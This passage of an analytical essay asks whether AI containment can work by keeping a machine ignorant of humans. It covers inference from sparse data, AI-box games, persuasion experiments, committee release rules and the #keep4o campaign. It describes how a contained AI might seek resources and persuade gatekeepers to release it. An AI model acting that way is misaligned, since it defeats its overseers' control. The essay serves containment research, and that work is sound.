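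In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added moral commentary instead of stories. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of principles, into about 10% of a 3-billion-parameter model's training documents. Models trained with these reflections from the start followed the principles better, and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than a model trained on data with harmful documents filtered out. Adding reflections only near the end of training did not improve the choices in dilemmas. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from examples added late, so researchers do not yet agree on when such text has to appear.

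Both experiments are evidence against relying only on a machine's ignorance of people. The models behaved better when their developers told them more about what people want from a machine, and a builder following premise 5 would have to withhold that information.

### Can a machine be benign if it does not know what hurts us?

A machine that knows nothing about people could seriously harm them without intending to. It might design a fast train whose acceleration injures the passengers, or cool a factory with a gas that people can't breathe. It also could not serve people's wishes, because it would not know them. On this view, keeping a machine ignorant of people might prevent it from manipulating them, but could never make it fit for release.

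Defenders of the idea can reply that many valuable tasks require no knowledge of people. One example is finding proofs that a program can check. Another is finding a material with a certain strength, weight and melting point, which engineers can test by measuring samples. In these cases people decide what is worth having, and the machine only has to find it.

The reply works well for proofs but less well for materials, because the engineers have to think of everything that matters. If they forget to rule out toxic dust, the machine has no reason to avoid it. People already test new materials before using them, but they would have to test this machine's inventions more widely, because it might not have avoided even obvious dangers.

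Medicine is a harder case because some of its questions require information about people. A drug company that wants a treatment for a liver disease could ask for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and a machine could work out the shapes and forces involved without knowing that the protein belongs to a person. To predict whether the molecule will damage the heart, the machine needs to know human physiology. Most of this information about people's bodies would be of little use for persuading anyone, but some of it would help, because pharmacology also records which substances calm people, frighten them or make them dependent.

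The company must also decide whether the drug is worth taking. Some patients would accept constant nausea for another year of life, and others would not. The machine could leave that decision to patients and doctors, but then it would work towards whatever measurements the company had specified. If the target were a lower level of some enzyme in the blood, it might propose a drug that lowered the enzyme but left people unable to eat. Trials would reveal the problem, but only late and after harming some volunteers. The machine could hardly begin to develop a drug for depression, since doctors recognise the illness largely by what patients feel and say.

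So the reply covers the chemistry of medicine and much of its physiology, but not psychiatry or the choice between treatments. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that developers can separate medicine from biology, at least in small models. To make a safe medical machine, developers would need to remove psychology while keeping medicine, and the experiment did not test whether they can.

A model that knows no medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions, which helps with the objection. After training on examples, the version whose medical tokens had been replaced refused such questions twice as often as an ordinary model, and it didn't refuse notably more of the other questions. It seems to have learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. A machine ignorant of people might similarly learn to stop and ask whenever a task mentioned them. But the filtered models were poor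 at telling one branch of medicine from another, so such a machine probably couldn't separate harmless requests about people from harmful ones. It would also go ahead with the fast train if nobody had mentioned passengers.

Withholding information about humans therefore works better for a machine that will stay contained than for one that people plan to release. Chalmers wanted to release the systems that turned out well, but someone would first have to teach them about humans. The builders would then lose the protection of premise 5 and face the same difficulty as with Cannell's retraining.

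### Assistants made from human text

Current AI assistants are nearly the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant recommended. Developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which is easier for a system that can infer what kind of person is writing. Minder and colleagues describe a common hypothesis that models learn to simulate many characters this way, and that later training assembles the assistant from them. Developers often reward answers that people prefer during that later training. This gives the assistant an incentive to use its broad model of people, and the transit engineers' difficulty arises with every answer that somebody rates.

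Rathi and Radford review a series of attempts to remove knowledge from trained models and conclude that it is extremely hard. A company that wanted a model ignorant of people would therefore have to train a new one on different data. That model would lack most of what customers now pay for, including the ability to understand a request in ordinary language.

Developers can still withhold narrower information. Tice and colleagues think it may remain useful to filter out detailed technical writing on how people monitor AI systems. A model trained without it would understand people in general but know less about the particular people watching it, unless it could look them up.

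## How much a machine can work out from a little information

The builders probably can't keep every trace of humanity out of a machine's data. Filters miss things, and Chalmers pointed out that a designed world reveals something about its designers. If a superintelligence could reconstruct human psychology from any such trace, premise 5, that the builders can withhold information about humans, would be false.

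Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for this worry in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an argument in the middle.

### Humanity as the contained machine

In the story, people have an average IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a sequence timed to reach Earth, and each flicker is a bit. After a month and a half people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits at each point. After ten years of study, they have two main theories, one of which is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid fits that theory, and physicists start to work out the other world's laws of motion. The third grid forces a major revision, and the next few add little.

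Thousands of years later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude from these clumsy lessons that the senders are not very bright, and begin to guess at their psychology. Once the aliens explain how to signal back, people learn more about them and persuade them to grant Internet access. Time passes far more slowly for the aliens, so only three of their days go by between the first conversation and humanity's first working nanomachines.

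Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. An ideal reasoner would weigh every possible explanation and adjust the weights correctly after each observation. Yudkowsky claims that such a "Bayesian superintelligence", watching a falling apple through a webcam, would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. If it could see a bent blade of grass, one frame might be enough.

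The story is less troubling for containment than it first appears, because the aliens hide nothing. If they kept sending a grid every ten years, people would have received about 100,000 grids, or 50 gigabytes, in the million years before they could reply. Many of those grids showed the aliens. A machine that has found only a repeated bark pattern in a simulated forest has far less information.

### Three frames of an apple

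The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in 2023 and found that its first few steps are sound. The machine could infer that objects exist, because a patch of red pixels changes together while the rest of the picture stays the same. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift further than points near its edge, and markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A solid, three-dimensional object explains this well. The machine could also work out the apple's speed from two frames and use a third to detect that the speed is changing.

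The next step, from acceleration to gravity, fails. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples half a metre apart do so with a force of only about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. On film, the apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against attraction. To explain their fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple lay out of view. It could explain the film more simply by supposing that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship.

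The film also can't show how the force changes with distance, so the machine could not pick out Newton's inverse-square law. General relativity would be even harder to infer. The evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers measured with telescopes. Henry Cavendish detected the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

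titotal's article invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. Neither program included Newtonian gravity or relativity, so a machine that deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from. A machine in a simulated world is in the same position. The scenery is better evidence of what its makers bothered to draw than of the physics they live under.

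Yudkowsky wrote only that the machine would be considering relativity, while titotal attacks the stronger claim that it would find the theory fairly likely. The weaker claim may well be true, but a reasoner that considers every simple law would be considering relativity before it saw anything through the camera. To be dangerous, a machine must also be able to tell the right hypothesis from its rivals, and titotal is right that this takes suitable observations.

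Einstein had few observations to work from when he developed general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses this example to argue that such discoveries require a leap to new axioms, which compressing data does not explain. A superintelligence might be very good at such leaps, but they are most useful in physics, where a few equations cover an enormous range of events. Human psychology resulted from a long series of evolutionary and cultural accidents, and nobody has found a short set of axioms from which it follows.

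### The limit on what data can teach

Let H stand for the facts about humans, D for everything that reaches the machine, including its own design, and C for whatever it concludes. The mutual information I(H; D) is the number of bits by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about H, on average. The data-processing inequality is

I(H; C) ≤ I(H; D).

No computation on the data can yield more information about humans than the data contains. If a video of a falling rock would look the same whoever had made the camera, then I(H; D), the mutual information between facts about humans (H) and the data (D), is zero, and no amount of analysis will reveal anything about the camera's makers.

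Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be inferred from a little information. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with something carries no information about it. But he argues that these limits are much higher than people imagine, comparing them to the power of a supernova, which is limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to withstand.

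The builders also cannot calculate I(H; D), because they would have to know how every other possible kind of creator would have designed the same machine and the same world. They can be sure that a limit exists without knowing whether it is ten bits or ten million.

A machine may also fall far short of the limit. In the LessWrong puzzle *Challenge*, readers try to find the short program that produced a file. The program uses only basic operations such as integer arithmetic, and the file contains plenty of evidence about it. Readers had quickly solved an easier puzzle, but *Challenge* says it would be a shock if anyone solved this one. A superintelligence would do better than forum readers, but nobody knows by how much.

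The inequality also does not limit what the machine can guess before it sees any data. Suppose it works out, from mathematics or from watching its own world, that complex creatures usually arise by natural selection. It could then expect its makers to want some things and avoid others, and to have learned to cooperate, since a solitary species would be unlikely to build computers. These guesses would require no data about humans, so the builders could not filter them out. The machine could use them to come up with general approaches, such as being useful or offering a trade. But they would not teach it a language, so a machine that had never encountered human words could not use them to plead with anyone.

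### Thirty-three bits

About 8.3 billion people are alive, and log₂ of 8.3 billion is about 33. So 33 yes-or-no facts are enough to pick out one living person, if each fact halves the remaining candidates.

A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population. Picking out one person among 250 million, the US population around 1990, takes 28 bits of information. The three facts together provide up to 31 bits: at most 15 from the roughly 30,000 zip codes, another 15 from the about 29,000 birth dates in an 80-year span, and one from gender.

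The danger of a leak, however, depends much more on what the information is about than on how many bits it contains. A contained machine could use 33 bits to identify a person only if it already had a directory of people, and it would learn what that person fears or enjoys only if the directory included those details.

### A few clues in a log file

Suppose a machine has never seen any human data and assigns equal probability to 1,048,576 (2²⁰) kinds of creator. Its builders have carelessly left it a log file from the computer it runs on. The table shows how four clues might narrow the possibilities. The shares are invented, and the calculation assumes the clues are independent.

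| Clue | Share of kinds that would leave it | Information | Kinds remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in base ten | 1 in 8 | 3 bits | 131,072 |
| A clock that restarts after 24 hours | 1 in 16 | 4 bits | 8,192 |
| Few entries during a third of each day | 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 2,048 |
| Sound files with two channels | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1,024 |

Ten bits have ruled out more than 99.9% of the possibilities. The machine may now suspect that its makers have ten fingers, live on a rotating planet, sleep, and have two ears. The 24-hour day and the 60-minute hour come from ancient Egypt and Babylonia, and a machine without that information might wrongly conclude that its makers have twelve fingers.

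But suppose half of the original kinds would release a prisoner who looked distressed. If this is unrelated to fingers, days or ears, then half of the remaining 1,024 kinds would too, and the machine has learned nothing about whether to look distressed. A different clue in the same log could help it much more. If one worker regularly leaves instructions and another carries them out the next morning, the makers evidently rely on each other's promises. An engineer cleaning the file would probably think to remove the workers' names before thinking to remove that pattern.

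Reactions are more dangerous than any fixed set of clues. If the machine can try something and see how its observers respond, each response may give it a bit or more of information about the very question it is testing. Ten well-chosen trials could in principle identify which of the 1,024 kinds it is dealing with. Chalmers's ban on conversation is therefore probably more useful to the builders than a search for every base-ten number. Drexler's proposal to start fresh for each task would also keep the machine from building on earlier trials. In Yudkowsky's story, too, people escape only after the aliens have begun to talk with them.

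### Facts that language models pieced together

Most experiments on this sort of inference have used language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of human text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that its training documents never stated. They further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of hints, none of which was enough by itself to reveal the fact. They then asked the models about it without including any hints in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning.

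| Hints in training | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away | The city is Paris | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions | The rule, such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| Single coin tosses | Whether heads comes up 70% or 80% of the time | Low accuracy overall, but the probabilities that the models gave revealed the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
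| Outputs of two unnamed functions, mixed together | Which two functions | Poor, though better than guessing |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the right value 80% probability on average |

The city experiment used five cities, with about 5,000 hints for each. The models could also use what they had inferred. They gave the right answer 57% probability on average when asked which food people eat in the unnamed city, even when the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. The coin task required a model to combine many observations, because telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses.

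GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 hints in its prompt than when they trained it on the hints. They thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

Later work found similar abilities in newer models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots and could then infer which one had produced a set of example replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), a short guide by Evans, one of the 2024 researchers, lists work in which recent models combine two or three separately learned facts without writing down the steps. One of its example questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A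 model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably worked out the year, 1989, without writing it down.

These results mean that a developer who deletes every direct statement of a fact from the training data may not keep the model from learning it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies how language models learn points of grammar that are rare or absent in their training text. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers set aside the sentences that displayed it directly and found the 60,000 others that had most influenced the model. In all 15 cases, retraining without those 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy on the phenomenon more than retraining without a matched random group. So developers can trace at least some indirect hints if they know which piece of knowledge to test for.

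Broad filtering can still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues' models did not learn hazardous biology, so any hints the filter missed were not enough for models of that size. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models concentrated hints, whereas hints in ordinary training data are scattered among irrelevant documents.

### Traits and names from ordinary writing

Knowing who an observer was would help a machine influence them. Language models were already good at inferring personal traits in 2023. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, whose traits the researchers had labelled by hand, including age, sex, income and location. The best model, GPT-4, matched the labels with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 98%, and worst on income, at 63%.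 Because the labels were careful human judgements, the scores measure agreement with trained readers more than the truth.

The clues were often slight. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection, and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed every place name it could find. On the comments that human readers had found hardest, accuracy across the traits fell by only about eight percentage points, because those comments contained few explicit details to remove.

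AI models can now often identify a person from a description of their traits. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and gave a summary of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, named the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The agent also appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who try to hide. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that also uses measurements of writing style to attribute texts to their authors.

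Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' histories into two halves and had models match the halves. The share of users the models could match fell steadily with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates. A rough extrapolation to a million candidates suggests that models would match 35% of users, with nine out of ten guesses correct. Giving a contained model a few anonymous comments is therefore unsafe, even if someone has carefully removed the names. Without access to the web or some other list of candidates, though, the model could describe the writer but usually not name them.

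### A machine with nothing to recognise

All of these models had been trained on text about people before the experiment began, and the tasks relied on that training. GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 as Paris because it had already learned where Paris is. Without prior knowledge of geography, the distances would still have fixed the city's position relative to the others, but the model could not have inferred what people eat there.

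Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a model for the cause of such results. They trained Gemma 3, which has 12 billion parameters, on several tasks, including one in which it always chose the safe option without seeing a label such as "safe". Much of the training's effect was equivalent to adding a single fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. For the cautious model, that vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and their equivalents in other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already contained the general concept, and that the training only pushed it in that direction. If so, much of what looks like deduction from hints is closer to activating a concept the model already has, and hints about humans could not do this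 in a machine with no concept of a human.

A model can sometimes recognise a language from its accented letters. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out a language's features from sample text without recognising the language. The researchers considered disguising each language by swapping its letters around. But 87% of the languages written in the Latin alphabet have a unique set of special characters, and the model Qwen3.6 still named three to nine languages per run by their accents, so the researchers had to replace the accented letters altogether. A machine that had never heard of Polish, however, could learn from the letters ę and ł only that somebody used two unusual marks.

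The experiments therefore suggest that removing selected facts from human text is unreliable, but they are weak evidence about a machine that began with no human data, because none of them tested such a machine. It would have to form the concept of a person before it could recognise a particular sort of person, and the published success rates don't measure how hard that would be.

A more relevant experiment would train a model only on physical measurements and formal proofs, then give it a few traces of human activity, such as the log file above, and ask it to predict human choices. If even a small model beat chance, that would be strong evidence against premise 5. A small model's failure would be harder to interpret, since a larger model might still succeed, as GPT-4o did at a task that GPT-4o mini failed.

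## Would the machine use what it knows to win support?

A few facts about humans do no harm while they stay inside the machine. They matter if the machine can use them to make somebody give it more access, and Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence could. This is the main objection to his own proposal, and it relies on the idea behind premise 4, that a machine needs information about people to steer them. His argument has four steps:

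1. The machine wants more access to our world.
2. It knows something about human psychology.
3. It can therefore find messages or conduct that would lead an observer to grant the access.
4. Some observer has the power to grant it.

Chalmers treats the first step as a condition when he says that an AI++ that can communicate with us will get out if it wants to. He is confident about the third step for an AI++, calling it "straightforward" because the machine could reverse-engineer human psychology. For an AI+, he says only that there are presumably many things it could do or say. The only evidence he cites, in a footnote, is some games in which one person pretended to be the machine. Researchers have since measured how well real AI systems persuade people. The second step depends on how much a machine can work out from a little information, and this section assumes for now that it holds.

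### Why the machine would want access

The usual reason to think it would comes from Omohundro and Bostrom. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, summarise their argument that extra resources help with nearly any goal and that a machine is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps existing. The machine could therefore have a reason to seek support even if it didn't dislike confinement. If its goal is to find the strongest possible alloy, it would do better with a larger computer and its own laboratory, and somebody would have to give it both.

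The argument is most convincing for a goal with no natural end. A machine that has to name the best alloy it can find by Friday, on the computer it already has, would gain much less by getting out. An attempt to get out could also fail and get the machine shut down, so even a machine that would benefit from more access might not try. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI were attempts to remove the motive altogether by making the reward independent of an answer's effects on the outside world.

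The forum post *AI that doesn't want to get out* proposes writing the limits into the machine's goal. The machine sits in a sealed building stocked with energy, materials and all human knowledge, and has a week and ten thousand cubic metres of space to invent a cure for AIDS. It must leave the world as if it had spent the week in another universe, print its answer as a book, and shut down. Commenters objected that nothing physical can exist without affecting its surroundings, so the machine might have to do nothing, or might find a disastrous effect that the rules allow, such as a nuclear explosion, which arguably counts as waste heat. Another commenter thought the machine safe but unlikely to cure AIDS.

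If such a design worked, premise 5 would be unnecessary, because a machine with no wish to leave could safely read about us. But this answers Chalmers only if the builders know the machine's goals. They are containing it because they don't know them, so a cautious builder should assume that the first step holds.

### Yudkowsky's five games

The games in Chalmers's footnote are the AI-box experiments, which Yudkowsky began in 2002 to answer people who said that they could always refuse to release a machine. Two people talk by text for at least two hours. One plays a superhuman AI in confinement, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who wins by not letting it out. Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules after the first two games, though he says he had already kept to them:

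- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything real.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick does not count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking, but may resist in any way, including by simply refusing to be convinced.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has supplied one.
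- One gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in the AI box game against Nathan Russell, promising him $10 if the AI stayed in. In July he played against David McFadzean for $20. Both let him out. He later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game between other people, which the AI player also won.

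Three releases in five games is a rate of 60%, but even if the games were a random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time and, for the first games, accepted only opponents who favoured confinement and said they could not imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read them and insist that they would have held out, but this also stops anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in.

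The games made release too easy in some ways, because the gatekeepers knew that no dangerous machine existed and could not check any claim independently, since the AI player dictated the test results. They also made release too hard in some ways, because the AI player was only human, had hours where a real machine might have years, and could not offer a real cure for anything. Nobody can say which of these differences have the larger effect overall.

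If the players reported the outcomes honestly, the games show that text alone can change the mind of someone who had resolved to refuse. They do not test premise 4, because the AI player was always a human who knew what other humans are like. A proper test would need a second set of games in which the AI player knew nothing about people, and no human could play that role.

### Better than professional persuaders

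Controlled experiments usually measure a smaller effect than the machine's release, such as how far a conversation moves a stranger's opinion, but they have comparison groups and thousands of participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

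The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
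| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extends from opinions to actions, at least when little money is at stake.

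The AI systems lost their lead when they had to match the debaters by writing messages of about 55 words and waiting about a minute and a half before sending them. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to how much information the systems can supply in a short time. This supports premise 3, because builders can limit message length and speed without understanding the machine. However, the slowed systems still moved opinion as far as the best humans, the coached debaters, did.

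The participants were also poor judges of a persuader's accuracy. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). A gatekeeper with expertise and time to check would probably do better.

### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

AI systems have outperformed the best human persuaders, so human skill is evidently not the upper limit of persuasion. An earlier and larger experiment gives some idea of how much further persuasion could go. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend continued, ten tenfold increases would add only about 16 points. The researchers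 estimate that combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

They also mention theories of communication that put hard psychological limits on persuasion. Some results suggest that strong commitments are harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her. A trained gatekeeper may be at least as committed as a voter.

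None of this establishes a limit on how persuasive a superintelligence could be, because a trend among existing language models may not continue that far. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of the research has concerned public policy, with participants from the US and the UK. An average shift in opinion is also weak evidence of how likely a particular gatekeeper is to say yes, and the machine may need only one gatekeeper to agree.

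### How much it helps to know the listener

The persuaders in the 2026 experiments did not know the people they wrote to, so detailed knowledge of individuals probably contributed little to their success. How much builders can gain by hiding personal data, such as their own names, habits and histories, depends partly on how much more persuasive that data would make an AI.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with and without personal data about the person it was debating. The researchers recruited 900 people for 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers also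 varied whether people had weak, moderate or strong opinions on the topic, which made twelve conditions with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Compared with a human who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%. Without the data it raised them by 22%, and a human with the data lowered them by 16%, but neither of these last two differences was statistically significant. The comparison that matters for containment is between the two versions of GPT-4. The ratio of their odds is

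1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

so the personal data appeared to raise the odds by about 49%.

The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had miscalculated and that P was 0.07. The 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with odds more than twice as high. People who cite the original article as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive rely on a result that Salvi and colleagues have withdrawn.

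The UK experiment with 76,977 people was large enough to detect a small effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, changing only the general instructions could add 2.3 points, and one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another because OpenAI had trained it differently.

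Other experiments disagree about whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader's personal attributes. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which personalised messages did no better than a single generic one. But in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which reports studies with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages had significantly more influence when ChatGPT matched them to the reader's psychological profile. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results conflict because researchers personalise in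 different ways. A profile of someone's character may be more useful than their age and occupation.

Knowledge of the listener could still be useful even if a profile adds very little persuasion on average. A model in conversation learns about the other person from every reply, and these experiments measure only what a profile adds to that. In the UK experiment, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Adapting to the listener may explain part of the difference, though a conversation can also convey more information. Chalmers's ban on communication would prevent the machine from doing either.

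A more capable machine might also make better use of the same profile. An ideal persuader can ignore any fact that doesn't help, so extra knowledge never makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues along these lines that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best and by how much. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, say that their null result might be a lower bound on what AI can do.

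Hiding personal data from models like the current ones probably protects the gatekeepers less than one might expect, because these models persuade mostly through general skill. But none of these experiments tested hiding all information about humans. Every model in them had read an enormous amount of human writing, so a model "without personal data" still understood people in general and lacked only the facts about one of them. Premise 4 concerns a machine that has no such understanding. A profile may add so little because the models already know so much about what people are like. If so, a machine without this knowledge would be a far worse persuader.

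### When no single person can grant access

The fourth step of Chalmers's argument is that some observer has the power to grant access. He doesn't say how many people would have to agree. Yudkowsky's rules gave that power to one person. He suggested that others try versions with a committee, which he said would need much more time.

The table compares three rules for release, assuming there are five gatekeepers and the machine has a 20% chance of persuading each of them.

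| Who must agree | Chance of release if the gatekeepers decide independently | Chance if all five always react alike |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | 20% |
| At least three | 6% | 20% |
| All five | 0.03% | 20% |

If the gatekeepers are independent, requiring all five to agree makes release about 2,000 times less likely than letting any one of them approve it. If they always react alike, the rule makes no difference. Real committees fall in between because their members work for the same organisation, hear the same case and influence each other.

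The research on personalisation gives a reason to doubt that a committee of five would be a strong defence. If the same general case persuades most people, the machine does not need a different approach for each member, and the members' decisions will be more alike. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 groups by politics, psychology and other traits, and the AI systems were significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of them. This suggests that the systems' skill does not depend on a particular kind of listener. Builders could make a committee more independent by having some members judge only the results of outside tests, without reading anything the machine wrote.

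A compulsory delay would help too, because persuasion fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Gatekeepers could therefore vote twice, six months apart, without talking to the machine in between. They would lose six months of useful answers. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, so the delay might protect gatekeepers much less if they kept talking to the machine.

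Builders who follow Yampolskiy in never releasing a machine could also leave out any mechanism for giving it access. Adding one later would take work by several people, so a single gatekeeper whom the machine had persuaded could not give it access in a moment.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

In Chalmers's argument, the machine persuades people because it has a goal. But people may also rally to a machine that has not tried to recruit them, as many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

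OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. Under the slogan #keep4o, users called GPT-4o a companion and its successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a backlash so severe that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing a model that felt "like a friend of my heart".

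Attachment was only part of the reason for the campaign to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, and 6% expressed both a relationship with it and a practical dependence on it. Some users had built their working methods around the model and lost it without warning, and others objected to losing the choice.

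OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the campaign to save it continued. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in October a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. He did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared his request to keeping a cooked dish without demanding the recipe. Outside developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end that access in January 2027.

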